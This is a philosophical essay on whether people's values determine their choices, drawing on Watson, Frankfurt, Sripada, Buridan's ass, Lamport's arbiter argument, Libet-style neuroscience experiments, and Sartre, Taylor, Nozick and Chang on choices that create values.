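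The squash player wants to hit his opponent although he places no value on doing so. Watson thought that a person could also have a lasting desire for something he doesn't value, and compared two men who abstain from sex. One sees some value in sex but more in celibacy, so he regards abstinence as a loss worth bearing. The other believes his sexual desires are the work of the devil and thinks he loses nothing by abstaining. His desires may give him a reason to get rid of them, but a cold shower would serve that purpose as well as sex would.

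These desires can come from upbringing as well as from the body. Someone raised to think divorce is wicked may recoil from it long after she has stopped seeing any justification for staying married. She expresses her reluctance in the language of values, but Watson did not count it among her values because it persists regardless of her judgment.

Watson then distinguished two systems. An agent's valuational system consists of the considerations that, together with her beliefs about the facts, lead her to an overall judgement about what she should do in her situation. Her motivational system consists of the considerations that move her to act. Let V(s) be the act that her valuational system recommends in situation s, and M(s) the act that her motivational system produces. In this sense of "values", the universality claim requires that

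V(s) = M(s)

whenever she chooses. If the squash player swings his racquet, M(s) is hitting his opponent, while V(s) is presumably shaking hands. He does what he intends to do, yet his own will stands in the way of what he values.

Watson understood free agency as the capacity to translate one's values into action, so that the valuational and motivational systems agree. He thought that only God, as traditionally conceived, has this capacity completely, because God's motivation comes only from his judgement. Other animals, as people usually think of them, have only appetites and passions, so they have no valuational system for their actions to conflict with. Human beings are "only more or less free agents, typically less", so the universality claim, read in this way, is false of them, although it is true of God.

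A person who acts against his values on one occasion may still have been free. The player might have been able to restrain himself but didn't. Watson acknowledged that he needed a further argument to show that agents in such cases are *unable* to get what they value.

### Ranked desires

In his 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished desires to do things from desires about desires, which he called second-order desires. A man curious about addiction, for example, might want to feel a craving for heroin without wanting the craving to make him take any. If he wanted a particular desire to move him to act, he would have a second-order volition. Frankfurt used the term "wanton" for a being with no second-order volitions, who doesn't care which of its desires moves it to act.

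A smoker wants a cigarette and also wants to refuse it. On Frankfurt's view, she identifies with the desire to refuse if that is the desire she wants to move her to act. When she gives in to the craving, it is still her desire, but she acts against the will she wants to have.

Watson objected that a second-order volition is only another desire. Adding it to the conflict doesn't explain why one of the competing desires should represent the smoker. She might not care which of her second-order desires wins, and then she would be a wanton one level up. Appealing to a third level raises the same question. Frankfurt had foreseen this, and replied that someone can commit herself decisively to a desire, so that no question about higher levels remains. Watson found this arbitrary, since it seems to mean only that she refuses to go any further. If commitment is what counts, she could commit herself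 directly to refusing the cigarette, without any desire about her desires. In *Free Will* (1982), an anthology he edited, Watson added that Frankfurt had the order of explanation backwards, because higher-order desires have no special authority unless the agent already identifies with them.

Watson thought that people usually ask which course of action is most worth taking, not which of their desires they want to act on. Once the smoker judges that refusing is best, she will naturally also want to act on her desire to refuse. This second-order volition results from her evaluation and does not give that evaluation its authority.

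But one can also ask why the smoker's evaluative judgement should represent her any more than her craving does. Watson answered that an agent can reject some of her principles and ends only from the standpoint of others she holds, so rejecting them all would leave her with no standpoint. This shows that she needs some values to judge anything, but not that every judgement she makes expresses what matters most to her.

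In *Free Action and Free Will* (1987), Watson wrote that his earlier view was too rationalistic and that it conflated valuing something with judging it good. People can wholeheartedly do something because it is fun or thrilling, even if they don't judge it best. Imagine a climber with three small children who thinks it would be better, all things considered, to give up climbing. On Saturday he sets off for the mountain in high spirits and doesn't feel that anything has overcome him. His motivation conflicts with his judgment about what is best, yet it would be strange to say that his will is obstructing him.

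The climber might secretly judge that climbing is best for him, but if our only evidence is that he went, we are again inferring the judgement from the act. Watson's later work allows a different description. Perring reports that Watson distinguished three sources of motivation: impulses that operate whether or not the agent endorses or cares about their objects, what she cares about, and what she endorses as a principle or end. On this account, the climber acts on what he cares about and against what he endorses. Frankfurt replied that even this gave evaluation too large a role in human action.

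### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim is wrong because it robs Jim's owner of her property. He sets off to turn Jim in, but when two men hunting for runaways question him, he lies to protect his friend. Afterwards he blames himself for being weak. Jonathan Bennett made the episode famous in philosophy in 1974 as an example of a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality.

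Huck acts against his better judgement as clearly as the smoker does, but most readers don't think he should have followed it. In a 2000 paper, Nomy Arpaly used a less dramatic example to argue that weak-willed acts can be rational. Emily has always thought it best to complete a doctorate in chemistry. She is restless and sad, and her talents lie elsewhere, but she dismisses these facts whenever she reconsiders. One day she impulsively leaves the programme. Arpaly thought leaving fitted Emily's beliefs and desires as a whole better than staying would have, and that her judgement in favour of staying was "just another belief". Defenders of the traditional view can reply that Emily still reasoned badly, since she went against her own conclusion about what her reasons supported. Both points seem right, because Arpaly's is about the reasons Emily had and the reply is about how she handled them.

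By Watson's 1975 test, Huck's values are the principles he would put forward in a cool moment, and those are the principles of a slave-owning society. They are harder to discount as products of upbringing than the reluctance to divorce, because Huck thinks his principles are correct, whereas the woman who recoils from divorce no longer sees any justification for her reluctance. But Huck's loyalty to Jim is hardly an alien urge like the squash player's, so it is unclear which values are really his.

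We should be suspicious of the claim that Huck's loyalty shows what he truly values if our only grounds are that loyalty won, or that we approve of it. If Huck had turned Jim in, someone could have said with equal confidence that property was his true value. The rest of his behaviour is better evidence. In the novel, he looks after Jim when nobody is hunting for him, and feels ashamed when he has hurt him. The most natural conclusion is that Huck has two genuine sets of values, one that he avows and one that he lives by much of the time. His choice to protect Jim comes from the second and goes against the first.

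### Broken resolutions and willpower

The philosopher Richard Holton argued in 1999 that what people ordinarily call weakness of will is abandoning a resolution too readily, rather than acting against one's better judgement. For Holton, a resolution is an intention that someone forms to withstand inclinations she expects to feel later. A woman might resolve on Monday to run five miles on Tuesday because she knows she will feel lazy. She is weak-willed if she stays at home out of laziness, but not if she stays at home because she broke her leg that morning.

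The two kinds of failure can occur separately. The man who got up to brush his teeth acted against his judgement but broke no resolution. If the smoker at the party sincerely comes to think that one cigarette is worth it, she breaks her January resolution but follows her judgement at the time. Her case refutes the claim that people's stable value-systems settle what they do, but not the claim that people always do what they currently judge better. Alison McIntyre has argued that someone who gives in and admits that she is wrong usually behaves more rationally than someone who talks herself into approving of what she does.

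How people keep resolutions is also puzzling if they always act on their strongest desire. *How is Willpower Possible?* (Sripada 2012) gives the example of Sally, who is on a diet when the waiter brings the dessert trolley. If her strongest desire is to eat the key lime pie, P1 implies that she will eat it and will not use willpower to stop herself. If her strongest desire is to keep to her diet, she doesn't need willpower.

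Jeanette Kennett and Michael Smith proposed that self-control at the moment of temptation is not an action. In their view, useful thoughts just occur to people, perhaps from habit. For example, a biscuit suddenly looks like a lump of fat, and the desire for it fades. Mele described a man who most wants to keep watching golf on television, but who can also order himself to get up and paint the shed. He can give the order while still watching, and it may then change what he wants most.

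Sripada thought that people can resist a desire even while it is their strongest. In his main example, Mike has been terrified of dogs since a Labrador bit him as a child. He is sitting on his boss's sofa when her Labrador comes in and paws at his legs. For several minutes Mike's strongest desire is to run, but he holds himself still by an effort of will and never begins to get up.

To explain this, Sripada divided the mind into a deliberative system, which weighs reasons, and an emotional system, which includes fears and cravings. Only the deliberative system can start an exercise of willpower, and only motives within that system affect whether it does. Mike's fear therefore doesn't affect whether he tries to resist it, although it does affect whether he succeeds. Once he tries, regulatory processes suppress the fear or stop it from becoming movement. Sripada compared these processes to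 a forklift. A man's desire to raise a load makes him press a button, but the machine supplies the power. Similarly, a weaker desire can defeat a stronger one by triggering regulatory processes, whose power is not part of the desire's own strength.

A defender of P1 will say that Mike must have wanted to stay more than he wanted to run, since he stayed. Without some other measure of strength, this is the circular reasoning Reid complained about. Sripada suggested other signs of strength. A stronger desire draws more attention, makes its object more appealing and has more influence on the systems that select actions. By those signs, Mike's fear might well be stronger throughout. But Sripada's example stipulates that it is, and someone would have to measure these signs in people like Mike to show that such cases occur.

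Willpower of this kind may also be less common than the examples suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by Matthew Haug suggesting that people with a reputation for self-control face fewer inner conflicts, because they direct their attention so that competing desires seldom become strong. A smoker who knows this might spend the evening at the cinema to avoid temptation. Her values would then determine that she doesn't smoke, through a choice she made before anybody offered her a cigarette.

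### Which versions of the claim survive

Davidson was certain that people sometimes act against a clear and steady judgement, but he admitted that this can't be proved. Someone who holds that people always choose what they judge better can always suggest that the smoker's judgement lapsed as he struck the match, and sometimes it surely did. But Sam gives his opinion between glasses, when it would have been more comfortable to say that he deserved a drink. Unless there is separate evidence that he is lying or confused, we should believe him. The claim that people always choose what they judge better is therefore very probably false. So is the identity claim, if "values" means judgements of what is better, and so is the corresponding claim about preferences, if a preference is a comparative evaluation.

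Value judgements may still make choices much more probable. Most people who think it best to go home do go home, and nothing about Sam or the smoker suggests otherwise. These cases are also consistent with the guise of the good. The smoker expects some pleasure, the man who brushes his teeth thinks it will do them some good, and Huck is helping a friend. Each acts for a reason based on something he or she cares about. But the smoker and Sam lack, in their own view, a good enough reason to act as they do *instead of* taking the better course. Values can therefore supply the reason for an act without determining whether the agent chooses that act over the alternative.

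If "values" means any motives at all, weakness of will is not a counterexample, because cravings and pangs of conscience are motives. Self-control is a harder case for this version of the claim. Sripada imagines that on Monday Sally's willpower defeats her desire for pie. On Tuesday all her desires are exactly as strong, but somebody has slipped her a pill that weakens the brain circuits she uses to restrain herself. She tries just as hard to resist but eats the pie. If the mind works as Sripada thinks, her motives explain both why she resists and why she gives in, but the pill causes the difference between the two days.

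## Choosing between equally good options

On both days, Sally's desire for the pie was stronger than her desire to keep to her diet. But sometimes a person's motives favour two options equally, and then nobody could predict her choice from them. Philosophers have argued about such ties for centuries, usually with the example of a hungry donkey between two identical piles of hay.

### The ass and its relatives

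Buridan's ass stands midway between two identical bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to choose one over the other. The story is named after Jean Buridan, a fourteenth-century French philosopher, but *God's problem of multiple choice* (Strickland) credits him with a version about two roads of equal length to the same place. The theologian al-Ghazali had already described a man facing two equally tempting dates. *Don't Be an Ass* (Champagne, 2015) reports his conclusion that anyone who studies choice must accept that there is a power to tell two similar things apart.

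Descartes called the indifference he felt when he had no reason to favor either option the lowest grade of freedom, and attributed it to a defect in his knowledge. Spinoza doubted whether someone stuck between equally good options, like Buridan's ass, would still count as a person.

Leibniz compared motives to weights in a balance, which does not move when the weights are equal. He accepted that Buridan's ass would starve if it were drawn equally to two meals, but he denied that this could happen. In his *Theodicy* (1710) he argued that no plane through the middle of the ass could divide the universe into two matching halves. He thought that something always differs between the two sides, inside the animal or outside it, and that small perceptions the chooser is unaware of tip the will.

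Leibniz was surely right that no plane through the ass divides the universe into two identical halves, but a physical difference between the two sides need not be a difference in what the ass wants. Champagne points out that the weights in this problem are preferences, so an extra wisp of hay does not automatically make a bale more attractive. If a twist in its gut makes the ass lean to the left, the twist may explain why it ate the left bale. But the twist is a motive only in the very broad sense that anything contributing to an action is one.

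### Picking a can of soup

In a 1977 paper, *Picking and Choosing*, the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser argued that ties between options are real and common. In their terms, we choose among options when our taking one is "determined by the differences in one's preferences over them", and we pick when we take one without any such difference. Their standard example of picking was a shopper who wants a can of soup and faces a row of identical cans on a supermarket shelf. The legal scholar Sunstein quotes their definition of choosing in *Picking vs. Choosing* and names their paper as a major influence on him.

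Ulatowski (2021), in *Future Intentions, Plans, and the Problem of Buridan’s Ass*, gives three conditions for a case of this kind:

1. The agent can take only one of x and y.
2. She does not prefer either to the other.
3. She prefers having one of them to having neither.

The second condition also fits options that a person cannot rank at all. *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025) discusses hard cases in which each option has reasons behind it, but these run out when the agent sets them against the reasons for the others. In the soup aisle the options are simply equal. A utility function gives both cans the same number, so

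C({left can, right can}) = {left can, right can}

The shopper's preferences fix this set, but she puts only one can in her basket.

Anyone who denies that a shopper can take one of two similar cans without preferring it must hold either that she never takes a can or that she always prefers the one she takes. The first is false, since shoppers do take cans. The second is harder to rule out, because she may have preferred the left can for being a little nearer or having a smoother label. We could test this by offering her a penny to take the other can. If she always accepts, any preference she has is worth less than a penny to her. If she also swaps whenever we merely ask, and swaps back just as readily, a hidden preference becomes very hard to believe.

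Champagne argues that offering her a possible tie-breaker, such as telling her that the can in her hand weighs a fraction of a gram less than the one beside it, changes her situation without showing what moved her before. In his view, the options are tied once they match perfectly or she stops caring about further differences, whichever happens first.

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster suggested that people pick an option because of some feature unrelated to its value, such as how much it stands out. Champagne objects that this turns picking back into choosing, and he would rather accept a separate power to pick. This seems too hasty, since a shopper may reach for the can that catches the light without thinking it would make a better lunch. Stone (2011), in *The Concept of Picking*, holds that when reasons don't single out an option, people fall back on a causal process unrelated to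 reasons. If that is right, every act of picking can have a cause, and we need no special power to explain it.

### What the shopper chose

A defender of the universality claim can divide the shopper's act in two. She preferred having soup to going without, so her values determined that she would take some can. Chance or habit then settled which can she took, which was not a choice. Stone uses "choose" in the same way when he writes that such an agent picks but does not choose.

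A critic will answer that the shopper took this can on purpose. She saw both cans, knew she could have either, and reached for the left one. If asked why she took that one, she will say "no particular reason", which Anscombe allowed as an answer about an intentional act. The shopper knows which can she is taking, unlike the woman who turned on the light without knowing that she was alerting a burglar.

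The two sides agree about what happened in the aisle but disagree about whether "choice" covers picking. If any selection among options that the agent takes to be open is a choice, then taking the left can was a choice that the shopper's values did not determine. Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser define choices more narrowly, as selections determined by preferences, so preferences determine every choice by definition. Anyone who uses their definition to defend the claim that values determine every choice has to admit that people constantly select things on purpose without choosing them.

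Some readings of the universality claim could still be true even if picking is choosing. The shopper's wish for soup is her reason for taking the left can, and it raises the probability that she will take it from roughly zero to about a half. So her values still determine her choice in the two weaker senses of "determine". They do not necessitate her choice, because the right can would have satisfied them just as well. Something else may have necessitated it, such as the angle of her trolley.

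A choice between equally good options can have important consequences. A lifeguard may see two strangers drowning, equally far away and in equal danger, and have time to reach only one. Her values explain why she dives in, but not why she saves one stranger rather than the other.

### Intending without preferring

People can also pick in advance. Bratman imagined a man who can stop at one of two bookshops, finds them equally attractive, and knows that he cannot visit both. As Ulatowski explains, this makes trouble for Davidson, who identified an intention with an unconditional judgement in favour of an act. Such a judgement compares the act with its alternatives, and there are two ways to read the comparison:

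- **Weak:** he intends to go to A if going to A is at least as desirable as going to B.
- **Strong:** he intends to go to A if going to A is strictly more desirable than going to B.

In a tie, the weak reading implies that he intends to go to A and also intends to go to B. But if someone rationally has two intentions at once, he should be able to rationally intend both acts together, and this man knows he can't do both. The strong reading implies that he has neither intention. Yet people in his position do settle on a shop, and may plan the rest of the afternoon around it.

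The philosopher Joe Mintoff argued that the problem extends to every account that reduces intentions to preferences or to judgements of what is preferable. Suppose that at breakfast the man decides on shop A. If deciding means coming to judge A better, he has reconsidered a question he had settled, whether the shops are equally good, and changed his judgement without any new evidence. If he instead comes to prefer A while still judging the shops equal, his preferences no longer match his view of what is preferable. Mintoff added that some versions of the reduction credit people with motives that are too complex. For instance, the man might need a desire to acquire a preference so that he could break the tie.

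A man can walk to shop A while still thinking that shop B would have been just as good. His intention to go to A is perfectly rational, even though he doesn't prefer A. People do talk themselves into thinking that whatever they picked was better, but the objection requires only one person who doesn't.

Bratman's own theory treats intentions as parts of plans. Ulatowski objects that no plan shows why the chosen option is more desirable, but in a tie neither option is. In his other, more useful example, Colleen plans to buy the cola in the left-hand row of two, but finds three rows when she opens the fridge. It isn't clear which row her plan now requires, so she may have to pick again on the spot.

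A defender of the universality claim could count the man's intention among his motives, since it helps to explain why he turns towards shop A in the afternoon. The claim would then hold for his afternoon choice, but not for his choice at breakfast, when he formed the intention even though nothing he valued favoured A over B.

### Picking and drawing lots

Weintraub (2012), in *What can we Learn from Buridan's Ass?*, distinguishes whether the ass can choose from whether it can choose rationally, and answers yes to both. Strickland is more cautious about the second. He notes that starving is a third option, and the worst, so an ass that stood still because it had no reason to prefer either bale would end up with the option it had already rejected. But he also thinks that simply taking a bale would be irrational, because the ass would have no reason to take that one. He recommends using what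 the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath called an auxiliary motive, where the agent draws lots or tosses a coin and accepts the result.

Strickland's method still requires the agent to pick, because someone must decide which bale goes with heads before the coin can help. A second coin could settle that, but then someone must decide what heads means on the second coin, and so on. If picking is irrational, so is Strickland's method, and if it is acceptable to pick the meaning of heads, the agent could have picked a bale without the coin.

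There can still be good reasons to toss a coin. In *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making*, Stone (2014) lists four ways of deciding when reasons don't single out an option: picking, randomising, deferring and judging. Stone holds that each may suit different circumstances. A trivial choice, such as which soup to have, doesn't need a lottery. But if a hospital has one kidney and two equally suitable patients, a lottery prevents a doctor's unconscious preference for one of them from affecting the result.

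The defender's division of an act into two parts also fits coin-tossing, like that of the students who paid for a coin flip, much better than it fits picking. The shopper uses no procedure separable from taking the can. She makes a single, intentional movement of the arm.

### Deciding before a deadline

The American computer scientist Leslie Lamport took the starving ass more seriously than most philosophers have. Lamport (1984), in *Buridan’s Principle*, argued that some asses in this position really would starve, and that the balance need not even be perfect. His argument goes as follows:

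1. Put one bale at 0 and the other at 1, and let the ass start at some point x between them. Let Aₜ(x) be its position after t seconds.
2. An ass that is already at a bale stays there. So Aₜ(0) = 0 and Aₜ(1) = 1.
3. The ass is a physical system, so its later position depends continuously on where it starts. If we change x by a small enough amount, its position after t seconds changes as little as we like.
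4. A continuous function that goes from 0 to 1 takes every value in between. So for some starting points the ass is at neither bale after t seconds. By continuity there is a whole range of such points, not just one.
5. This holds for every t, including one long enough for the ass to starve.

Lamport's general principle is that nothing can guarantee a discrete decision within a fixed time if the decision depends on an input that varies continuously. Even if Leibniz is right that perfect ties never occur, the problem remains, because Buridan's ass also starves if it starts close enough to the point of balance.

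A simple model explains why we don't find dead donkeys between bales. Suppose that the ass's distance from the point of balance doubles every second. Then it is still undecided after t seconds only if it started within a stretch of width

2⁻ᵗ

on a line of length 1. That is about a thousandth of the line after ten seconds, and about a billionth after thirty. Real donkeys may behave quite differently, but Lamport gives the same kind of explanation: the dangerous range is so narrow that we would hardly ever put an ass in it, even if we tried.

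Even a few seconds of indecision can be fatal, though. Suppose a driver stops at a level crossing as a train approaches and must either cross or wait. If he arrives early enough, he gets across, and if he arrives after the train, he waits. By the same reasoning, at some arrival times in between, his car will be on the track when the train comes. He would probably start, hesitate, and switch between the pedals. Lamport considered it an open question whether any real accidents happen this way.

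People who hear this argument usually suggest a rule, such as "if you can't decide, stop". But the driver must then decide whether he is unable to decide, and the argument applies to that decision too. Others suggest that random disturbances would push him to one choice or the other. Lamport replied that randomness prevents anyone from deliberately putting him in the undecided range, but he can still land there by accident. Similarly, a random vibration is just as likely to keep a falling ball on a knife edge as to knock a balanced one off.

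Computer engineers ran into the same problem in circuits called arbiters, which must decide, for example, whether a signal arrived before or after a given moment. If the signal arrives too close to that moment, a wire that should carry 0 or 5 volts may carry 2.5, and different parts of the machine may read it differently. Engineers now give the circuit extra time to settle, which makes the probability of failure negligible but not zero.

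The third step is the weakest point in the argument. No experiment of finite precision can prove that nature is continuous. Quantum measurements seem to give discrete results, and Lamport admitted that he had no general argument that they obey the principle. But experiments can show that some decisions take far longer than usual. Engineers can design tests in which an arbiter that normally decides within a millionth of a second hangs for thousandths of a second. In his later note on *Buridan's Principle*, Lamport recalls that one reviewer for *Science* found the paper philosophically important, while another suspected it was a joke. The paper finally appeared in a physics journal in 2012.

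The argument bears on values because the varying input could be the strength of someone's motives. If a person's decision depends continuously on how strongly two options attract her, a near balance between them can delay her past any deadline. The driver on the track, for example, wanted to be off it and would have been happy on either side. People's values therefore cannot guarantee that they will choose in time. This does not refute the universality claim, which concerns only the choices that people actually make.

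### Pressing a key and giving to charity

Some of the most famous experiments on free will studied picking. In the 1980s the American neuroscientist Benjamin Libet and his colleagues asked people to flex a wrist whenever they liked and to report when they had consciously decided to do it. Before such movements, electrodes on the scalp record a slow build-up of brain activity called the readiness potential. Libet found that it began before the reported decision, and he took it to mark an unconscious decision to move. But his volunteers had no reason to move at one moment instead of another.

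*Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues, 2019) compared this kind of decision with one that people care about. Volunteers first rated 50 charitable causes. Then they saw the causes in pairs and pressed a key with the left or right hand. In some blocks of trials, their choice determined which of the two would get $1,000. In the others, both would get $500 whichever key they pressed. They had to respond as soon as they had decided, and occasional memory tests checked that they were still reading the names.

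The earlier ratings show how far people's key presses followed what they wanted:

| Decision | Average time | Agreement with earlier ratings |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 at stake, ratings far apart | 2.13 s | 99% |
| $1,000 at stake, ratings close | 2.52 s | 83% |
| Nothing at stake, ratings far apart | 0.98 s | 54% |
| Nothing at stake, ratings close | 1.00 s | 49% |

People nearly always chose the charity they had clearly rated higher when the key they pressed affected where the money went. When it didn't, their choices were close to chance, although a few people seem to have leaned slightly towards the charity they preferred. They still cared about one charity more than the other, but they had no reason to care which key they pressed.

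Maoz and colleagues analysed brain recordings from 18 people. They found a clear readiness potential before the presses that made no difference, and no reliable one before the donations. Individually, 14 of the 18 people showed a significant readiness potential before the inconsequential presses, and 5 did before the donations. The difference remained when the researchers compared each person's faster donations with their slower inconsequential presses, which took much more similar amounts of time. A later signal, linked to preparing to move one particular hand, was about the same in both conditions, so differences in finger movement probably don't explain the result.

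To explain the result, they adapted a model by Aaron Schurger and colleagues in which random brain activity drifts up and down until it crosses a threshold and triggers a movement. If researchers look back from the moments of crossing and average the recordings, they will see a slow rise, even though nothing was decided when the rise began. (Share prices also rise, on average, in the days before they reach a record high.) Maoz and colleagues gave each key an accumulator whose level x changes by

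dx = (I − kx) dt + c dW

where I is a steady push towards pressing that key, k is a leak that pulls the level back down, and c is the size of the random noise dW. Whichever level reaches 0.3 first wins. Without noise, each level would settle at I/k. For donations with ratings far apart, the fitted values put this at about 0.44 for the preferred cause and 0.12 for the other, so only the preferred one would reach the threshold. For the corresponding inconsequential presses, the figures are about 0.45 and 0.40, and the noise is almost three times as large. Both levels would reach the threshold, and noise has a large influence on which gets there first.

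The model fits the times and ratings well, but its support for the explanation of the brain signal is weaker. Maoz and colleagues assumed that a separate process, in a brain region they did not identify, triggers the donations, and that the noisy process has no threshold on those trials. It is therefore unsurprising that the model produces almost no build-up before a donation. They also considered whether the readiness potential reflects an extra effort to break the tie. They replied that such an effort should have made people slower, but people were more than twice as fast.

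It is also unclear whether the signal was absent before donations or only much weaker. The main analysis gave inconclusive evidence for its absence. When the researchers measured the change from a baseline shortly before the movement, the data were about three times as likely if there was no signal as if there was one, which is only moderate evidence. Even a much weaker signal would be hard to reconcile with Libet's reading, since people were preparing to press a key in both conditions.

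Libet-style findings therefore give us little reason to think that an unconscious decision comes before choices like the donations. Maoz and colleagues did not show that consciousness has a larger role in those choices, and they did not ask people when they became aware of deciding. They also expected other brain activity to come before a donation, including activity in circuits that represent value. Anyone arguing that the brain settles valued choices before people are aware of them would have to find such activity and show that it comes before the conscious decision.

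## Whether choices can create values

Maoz and colleagues compared people's donations with ratings collected beforehand, assuming that values precede choices. Some philosophers reverse this order. They hold that what matters more to a person may be unsettled until she chooses, and that her choice then settles it.

If a choice creates a value, that value cannot have caused the choice, since causes don't come after their effects. But values the agent already had might have caused it. So a choice that creates a value counts against the claim that values determine every choice only if the agent's existing values left that choice open.

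### Sartre's student

In *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, Sartre (1946) described a student who came to him for advice during the Second World War. The student's brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and his father was inclined to collaborate with the Germans. His mother lived only for him. He could stay with her or leave for England to join the Free French Forces. Staying would certainly help one person, while leaving might help a whole nation, but he might also get stuck in a Spanish camp on the way or end up filling in forms in an office.

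Sartre thought that no moral rule could settle the student's choice. Christian doctrine required him to love his neighbour, but his mother and his fellow soldiers all had a claim to that love. Kant's ethics required him to treat people as ends and never merely as means, but whichever option he chose, he risked using somebody as a means.

The student proposed to follow whichever feeling was stronger. Sartre replied that the student could show he loved his mother enough to stay with her only by staying, so he could not use the strength of his love as a guide. Sartre's advice was "You are free, therefore choose, that is to say, invent." His reply measures a motive's strength by whether it prevails, a practice Reid had complained about. It seems exaggerated, since the student had lived with his mother for years and must have had other evidence of how much he loved her.

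Sartre also held that to choose something is to affirm its value, and that nobody can choose the worse. So he agreed with defenders of the identity claim that choices and values always match. But the match holds in both directions, so people can accept it whether they think that choices determine values or that values determine choices. The smoker at the party, who acts against her own judgement, is a problem for both views.

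The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean-Paul Sartre* contrasts him with the German philosopher Max Scheler. Both thought that people are guided in their moral choices by an image of the person they should be, but Scheler held that people discover this image, while Sartre insisted that they create it. When critics said that this made morality a matter of whim, Sartre compared the student to a painter. Nobody can say in advance what a painter ought to paint, yet the finished picture has values that appear in its coherence.

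### Taylor's reply

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor answered Sartre in "Responsibility for Self" (1976), which Watson included in his anthology. According to *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, Taylor later revised and republished the paper as "What Is Human Agency?" (1985). He argued against the idea that values rest on a radical choice, a choice not based on any reasons.

Taylor argued that the student's story shows the opposite of what Sartre wanted it to show. The student faces a cruel dilemma because his mother and his country each have a claim on him that he did not create. If he had created the claims by choosing, he could end the dilemma at any time by declaring one of them void, and he could create an equally grievous dilemma about whether to go out for an ice cream.

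Taylor then imagined a man with a sick mother and no rival duty, who can stay with her or take a holiday on the Riviera. Suppose that the judgement "I owe it to her to stay" has to come from a radical choice. There are several ways this might happen:

- The man thinks about the two options and becomes increasingly sure that he ought to stay. In that case he has come to see an obligation, and he has not chosen it.
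- He simply finds himself staying. Taylor doubted that this is a choice at all.
- He consults his preferences and finds that he would rather stay. His talk of obligation then dresses up a preference.
- He chooses without regard to anything that attracts him to either option. Taylor thought that this would not be intelligible as a choice.

The shopper who takes one of two identical cans is consistent with the last point, because her wish for soup guides her even though it favours neither can. Taylor's argument rules out a choice that responds to nothing, but establishing the universality claim would take much more.

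The argument is convincing against the view that people choose all their values. It doesn't rule out a more modest view, because Taylor allowed that someone can make a radical choice *between* two values he already holds. The student may see neither claim as superior, and then, in Taylor's words, he "just throws himself one way".

Taylor thought that people help to shape their values by putting into words their largely inarticulate sense of what is important, because doing so changes that sense. Suppose that a man trying to lose weight has thought of his struggle as a matter of dignity, and someone persuades him to see it as a way of getting more satisfaction overall. He still wants to stop eating cream cakes, but Taylor thought that his desire would now be a different kind of motive. The man cannot adopt just any description, though, because some would be self-deceiving.

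### Decisions that give reasons their weight

The American philosopher Robert Nozick developed the more modest view in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). He held that the reasons for and against an act often have no precise weights before the decision. The person assigns the weights in deciding, rather than discovering them.

Before the student decides, neither his reasons for staying with his mother nor his reasons for fighting outweigh the other set. Whichever option he chooses, he makes the reasons for it weightier in deciding, and he acts because of this. He therefore acts on what he then counts as his stronger reasons. Nozick compared this to a measurement in quantum mechanics, where on one interpretation a particle has no definite position until somebody measures it. The weights also set a precedent, as a court's ruling does. If the student stays with his mother, he has some reason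 to give family the same weight the next time it conflicts with politics, although he can overturn the precedent.

The obvious objection is that the weighting is arbitrary. If the student's existing values explain why he gave more weight to his mother, then those values determined his choice and the new weights made no difference. If nothing about him explains it, then the new weights are no more his values than the result of a coin toss would be.

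Nozick replied that a decision can be *self-subsuming*, meaning that the principle a person adopts in making it also applies to the decision itself. Suppose a woman is torn between a safe job and a risky one. She takes the risky job and resolves to give more weight to adventure from now on. Making that resolution is itself adventurous, so her new principle supports her decision to adopt it.

But if she had taken the safe job and resolved to be more cautious, that would have been a cautious decision. Each principle supports itself, so self-support cannot explain why she adopted one rather than the other. The reply does show how her decision differs from a coin toss, since she understands it as expressing a principle and commits herself to a way of deciding later cases. Whether this is enough to make the decision free depends partly on one's view of undetermined choices in general. The important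 point for the universality claim is that, on Nozick's account, her earlier values did not settle which weights she gave.

### Two careers and a pay rise

Nozick's account requires some choices that the agent's reasons do not already settle. If these arose only when two options were exactly equal, they would mostly be trivial, such as choosing between identical cans of soup. The American philosopher Ruth Chang used an argument based on small improvements to argue that they are far more common.

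Suppose a graduate could become a lawyer on £60,000 a year (L) or a philosopher on £40,000 (P). She has thought hard about both careers and judges neither to be better. The law firm then offers her another £1,000 (L⁺).

1. L is not better than P, and P is not better than L.
2. L⁺ is better than L, because it is the same job with more money.
3. If L and P were equally good, anything better than L would also be better than P.
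4. But L⁺ is not better than P. An extra £1,000 doesn't settle which of these lives she should lead.
5. So L and P are not equally good.

A penny would have decided the shopper's choice between two identical cans, but £1,000 does not decide the graduate's choice. If a utility function gives equal numbers to options whenever neither is better, it cannot represent her judgements, because it would need u(L) = u(P) and u(L⁺) = u(P), but also u(L⁺) > u(L). Her judgements also violate the economists' axiom of completeness.

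One could object that one of the careers is in fact better and she doesn't know which. This may often be true, because nobody can foresee how forty years in a law firm will go. Chang answered with an example in which ignorance is less plausible. A person who has just tasted a cup of coffee and a cup of tea can judge that neither tastes better to her, and it is hard to see what she could be missing. Making the tea slightly more fragrant still need not make it taste better than the coffee.

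The small-improvement argument shows only that the three familiar relations do not hold between the two careers. Chang added that the careers are still comparable, through a fourth relation she called parity. To support this, she compared Mozart and Michelangelo as creative artists. Mozart clearly surpasses a terrible sculptor, who could be improved in tiny steps until he is as good as Michelangelo. If Mozart is comparable with the terrible sculptor, and no tiny step along one dimension can make two artists incomparable, then Mozart must also be comparable with Michelangelo. Critics suspect that this argument has the same flaw as the argument that a single grain of sand must be a heap because removing one grain never turns a heap into something else.

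### Committing to an option

If two careers are on a par, a person's reasons don't determine which she should take. Chang thought that the person can then create a new reason by committing herself to one of them. Elson, in *What Does Incommensurability Tell Us About Agency?*, compares Chang's view to a playground. The fence is made up of what Chang calls given reasons, which people find rather than create. Inside it, a person can create further reasons to choose one option over another. She can't create a reason to commit murder, because her given reasons exclude it.

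People can clearly create reasons in some ways. A man who promises a friend £10 gains a reason to hand it over, but he creates that reason by making a promise, which is a new fact in the world. Chang makes the more radical claim that the graduate can, by an act of will, make an existing fact about philosophy, such as its freedom, count as a reason for her in a way it did not before. She could instead drift into one of the careers, as Chang remarked that many law students do.

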